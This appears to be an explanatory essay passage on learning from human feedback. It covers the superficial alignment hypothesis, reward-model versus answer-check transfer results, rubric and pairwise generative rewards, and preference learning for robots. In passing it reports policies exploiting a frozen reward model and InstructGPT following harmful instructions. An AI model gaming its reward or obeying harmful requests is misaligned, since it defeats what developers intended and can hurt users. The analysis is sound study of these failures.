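*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) attributes some of this dispute to vague terms and proposes measuring how long a program has to be to get a given level of performance out of a model. The program might be a short prompt or a large file of changes to the network. If a short one is enough, the model already contained most of what the task needs. The study compared randomly initialised, pretrained and post-trained versions of two open language models, SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B. The post-trained versions needed much shorter programs than the pretrained ones to reach the same strong performance.

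This supports the idea that post-training makes existing abilities easier to use. It also suggests that "superficial" is misleading, because an ability that takes a very long program to bring out isn't much use to someone typing a question. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback, since post-training usually includes imitation and sometimes automatic checks.

Results from summarisation also support the pretraining explanation. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the pretrained network raised it by about 1.8. But a larger network may simply learn more from each comparison. A cleaner experiment would remove everything about a particular value, such as respect for other people's belongings, from one model's pretraining text, then give the same feedback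 to that model and to one of the same size pretrained on the full text. If they behaved equally well when that value mattered, the result would be evidence against the pretraining explanation.

If the explanation is right, language models are a counterexample to the claim that learning from feedback fails on open tasks. But they provide less evidence about feedback on its own, because the text they were trained on met part of the condition that the criteria be complete before the first comparison was made. Other systems will benefit only to the extent that they have something similar.

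### Training on chat and testing on mathematics

Developers now train language models with both reward models and verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how well the gains from each transfer to the other's usual tasks. They varied the prompts and the reward separately, whereas earlier comparisons had usually changed both together. Each main run used 5,000 prompts and the same reinforcement-learning algorithm.

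The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has four billion parameters. Prompts came from competition mathematics, questions with known answers in many subjects, or open-ended chat. The reward came from checking the final answer or from a reward model that was never given a correct answer. The table gives the percentage correct on tests of mathematics (MATH500) and programming (HumanEval). For the two conversation tests, it gives the percentage of comparisons the model won, as judged by another language model.

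| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

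Training language models on chat improved their mathematics almost as much as training them on mathematics did. Reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to 20.0%, so the improvement wasn't just tidier formatting. Mathematical training did slightly better on the harder AIME competition problems, raising accuracy from 7.7% to 14.3%, compared with 11.7% for chat training.

Training with answer checks also improved conversation, but well short of what chat training achieved. Mathematical training with answer checks produced about 45% of chat training's improvement on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard. More data of the same kind did not close the gap. General-Reasoner, which other researchers trained on 230,000 prompts with known answers, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard. Changing only the reward helped little with mathematics prompts and much more with questions in many subjects,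 presumably because those questions leave more room for one correct answer to be better than another.

Closed training brought only part of the available improvement in conversation, as the non-transfer argument would suggest. However, training on open-ended prompts transferred almost perfectly to closed tests, which a strict separation between the two kinds of task would not have predicted. This finding suggests that a reward model trained on preferences can encode a good deal about correct reasoning.

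The amount of data needed supports the pretraining explanation more strongly for some abilities than for others. With only 1,000 chat prompts, the model had already made its full gain in programming and nearly two thirds of its gain on MATH500, while its AlpacaEval score was 34.8 and still rising steeply. Larger sets of prompts also meant more training steps, so Yin and colleagues could not separate the effects of the two. The reward model had also learned from a much larger collection of preferences, so the 1,000 prompts were not the only source of feedback. The type of training mattered too, since imitating 5,000 chat conversations lowered the MATH500 score to 46.2.

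A language model scored the conversations, and it may favor the same kinds of replies as the reward model. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored every model lower but still put chat training ahead, with 21.9 against 8.9 for mathematical training on AlpacaEval. The pattern also held for a model with eight billion parameters. However, the tests covered only single answers, without extended reasoning or long tasks involving tools, so a model that writes a better reply to one message might still misjudge what a user would accept late in a long project.

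### Rubrics and written judgements

A rubric-based reward is meant to score answers to open-ended requests with some of the precision of an answer check. A person or a language model lists the criteria that a good answer to a particular prompt should meet and gives each a weight. A judging model checks the answer against the list, and training uses the total as the reward.

For a question about chest pain after exercise, the rubric might give 5 points for advising urgent care, 2 for asking how long the pain lasted and 1 for avoiding jargon. An answer that meets the first and last criteria would score 6 out of 8, or 0.75. Developers can see why it got that score, which they can't do with an ordinary reward model. Like a set of written principles, a rubric can include a value even if no comparison between answers ever depended on it.

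The reward still covers only what is on the list. If the answer above also recommended a dangerous dose of aspirin, it would still score 0.75 unless the rubric had a line about doses. A general line such as "contains no harmful advice" would help only if the judging model classified the dose as dangerous. Rubrics therefore split one hard judgement into easier ones, but those may not cover everything that matters.

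Some reward models that have no rubric now also write out their reasons. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary reward models, which use the Bradley–Terry loss, with generative ones, which write a judgement and then name the better answer. The generative models ranked answers much better in the paper's tests, but much of that advantage disappeared in reinforcement learning. Developers had been using the probability that the model assigned to naming one answer as that answer's score. After the model has written out its reasoning, that probability is often close to 0 or 1, so it is a poor measure of how much better an answer is.

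Their remedy is to go back to comparisons. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, the judge compares them in pairs, and each answer's reward is proportional to its number of wins. Four consistently ranked answers would win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons. If the judge's preferences form a circle, the method looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the judge's votes. Compared with using probabilities, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.8% to 41.3%, and on a harder version of Arena-Hard from 8.0% to 11.2%.

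Counting wins has the usual limitation of comparisons, because four excellent answers and four terrible ones would both score 3, 2, 1 and 0. Wang and colleagues can also compare answers with fixed reference answers, which gives the scores a steadier baseline. The human contribution is the data the judge learned from, so people's mistakes in that data can still affect the policy.

### People teaching physical robots

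Robotics has followed language modeling in starting from large pretrained networks. Octo, for example, learned from hundreds of thousands of robot demonstrations. But Bıyık reports in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that adapting such a model to a new task usually takes hundreds more demonstrations, which an expert gives by steering the robot remotely. That is impractical for someone who wants their home robot to load the dishwasher differently.

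Comparisons are easier to give, and the mathematics carried over from simulation almost unchanged. But a choice between two movements provides at most one bit of information, so picking out one of 1,000 possible reward functions takes at least ten comparisons even if every answer is perfect, and real answers contain errors. Researchers could collect 900 comparisons of short clips to train a simulated robot, but someone wearing a robotic exoskeleton can't try out hundreds of pairs of gaits.

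Bıyık and his colleagues therefore choose each question to maximise the information they expect from the answer. As in the backflip work, this favours pairs on which the candidate reward functions disagree. If one of two equally likely reward functions predicts a 90% chance that the user will prefer movement A and the other predicts 10%, the answer provides about 0.53 bits of information on average. The rule also avoids pairs that people find hard to choose between. It needed a tenth as much data as earlier methods. The group used a version that combined ratings with comparisons to learn how exoskeleton users preferred to walk.

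Other additions let people convey more with each piece of feedback. Users can report that two movements are about equal, or how strongly they prefer one. They can also correct a single movement in words, for instance by asking for larger slices of a dessert. Learning from these corrections took a little over half as long as learning from comparisons, because the user had to watch only one movement.

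ReWiND, a method from the same group, learns a reward model from videos of a robot performing tasks. The videos don't have to include the task the robot will learn next. Given an instruction, the model predicts how much of the task is complete at each frame of a video. The demonstrations all succeed, so the researchers create examples of failure by playing part of a video backwards. In a six-frame video of a robot picking up a cup, the first four frames have progress values of 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 and 4/6. Following them with frames three and two gives values of 3/6 and 2/6, and looks like the robot putting the cup down or dropping it. If a video is paired with the wrong instruction, every frame gets a progress value of zero.

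The robot then practises a new task using only a description in words and the reward model's scores. In simulation, this produced much higher success rates on unfamiliar tasks than earlier methods when data was scarce. However, the reward model is frozen while the robot practises, as in the Atari experiments where policies learned to exploit a frozen reward model. Reversed videos teach the reward model about one kind of failure, but they wouldn't obviously help it recognise others, such as a robot closing its gripper just behind the cup or knocking over a glass while picking the cup up.

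People working alongside a robot also reveal preferences through their own actions. In a laboratory study by Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, participants assembled pizzas while a robot passed them ingredients, and they could press buttons to approve or disapprove. The method assumes that the same preferences drive the person's actions and should guide the robot's.

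Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to its partner wanting to finish one pizza before starting another and wanting to build two at the same time. The partner then adds cheese to the first pizza instead of starting the second. If each preference gives its matching action a reward 2 points higher than the other action, the Bradley–Terry formula makes adding cheese 88% likely under the first preference and 12% likely under the second. The robot should therefore assign 88% probability to the first preference, even without a button press. Combining actions with button feedback improved preference estimates in simulation, and Candon and colleagues found a similar trend with real participants.

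These studies show that the algorithm works with physical machines and real people, provided that developers add efficient questions, richer feedback and pretrained models. The evidence on performance is much narrower than it is for language. A pizza station has known ingredients and fixed roles, and an exoskeleton has one wearer and one job, whereas a robot entering an unfamiliar home faces a layout, objects and residents' habits that are all new to it. A high success rate across many such homes, with residents judging the results after a few weeks, would be better evidence against the non-transfer argument than faster learning in the laboratory.

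### Whether the learned goal is the intended one

InstructGPT shows that a model's performance can improve much more than the assurance that it is safe. It was better than GPT-3 at doing what a prompt asks, so its output was less toxic when the prompt asked for respectful text and much more toxic when the prompt asked for toxic text.

This behavior was consistent with the model's training. The researchers had told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. "Do what the user asks" and "do what the user asks unless it would hurt someone" lead to the same answer on almost every ordinary prompt, so an 85% preference rate on such prompts can't show which rule a model has learned. In this case the researchers knew which prompts would separate the two rules and could test them, and they described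 the model's willingness to follow harmful instructions as perhaps its greatest limitation.

The researchers also found that some outcomes were too hard to judge. Labellers at first recorded whether an answer was potentially harmful, but this required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. The researchers replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer contained violent content or suited a customer assistant. Labellers also did not know where an answer would appear. A company might want its chatbot to keep people on its platform longer than they would like, and a labeller who saw only the prompt couldn't object.

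Some of the gaps were easier to find. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories instead of rejecting the premise. The researchers suspected that too few training prompts had contained false assumptions, and that the model tended to hedge because they had told labelers to reward humility. More varied feedback could address both problems, because people can easily recognize mistakes like the answer about socks.

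Much of a robot's continuing feedback may come from people stepping in when something goes wrong. Bıyık argues that robots should learn from the timing of these interventions and also from their absence. Absence is harder to interpret. Suppose a kitchen robot makes a mistake in 10% of its actions, its owner is watching half the time, and a watching owner stops 80% of mistakes and never stops a correct action. Then 60% of mistakes go uninterrupted, and the chance that an uninterrupted action was a mistake is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.90), or about 6%. A robot that treated silence as approval would learn from those mistakes as if they were successes, most often the ones its owner was least likely to notice.
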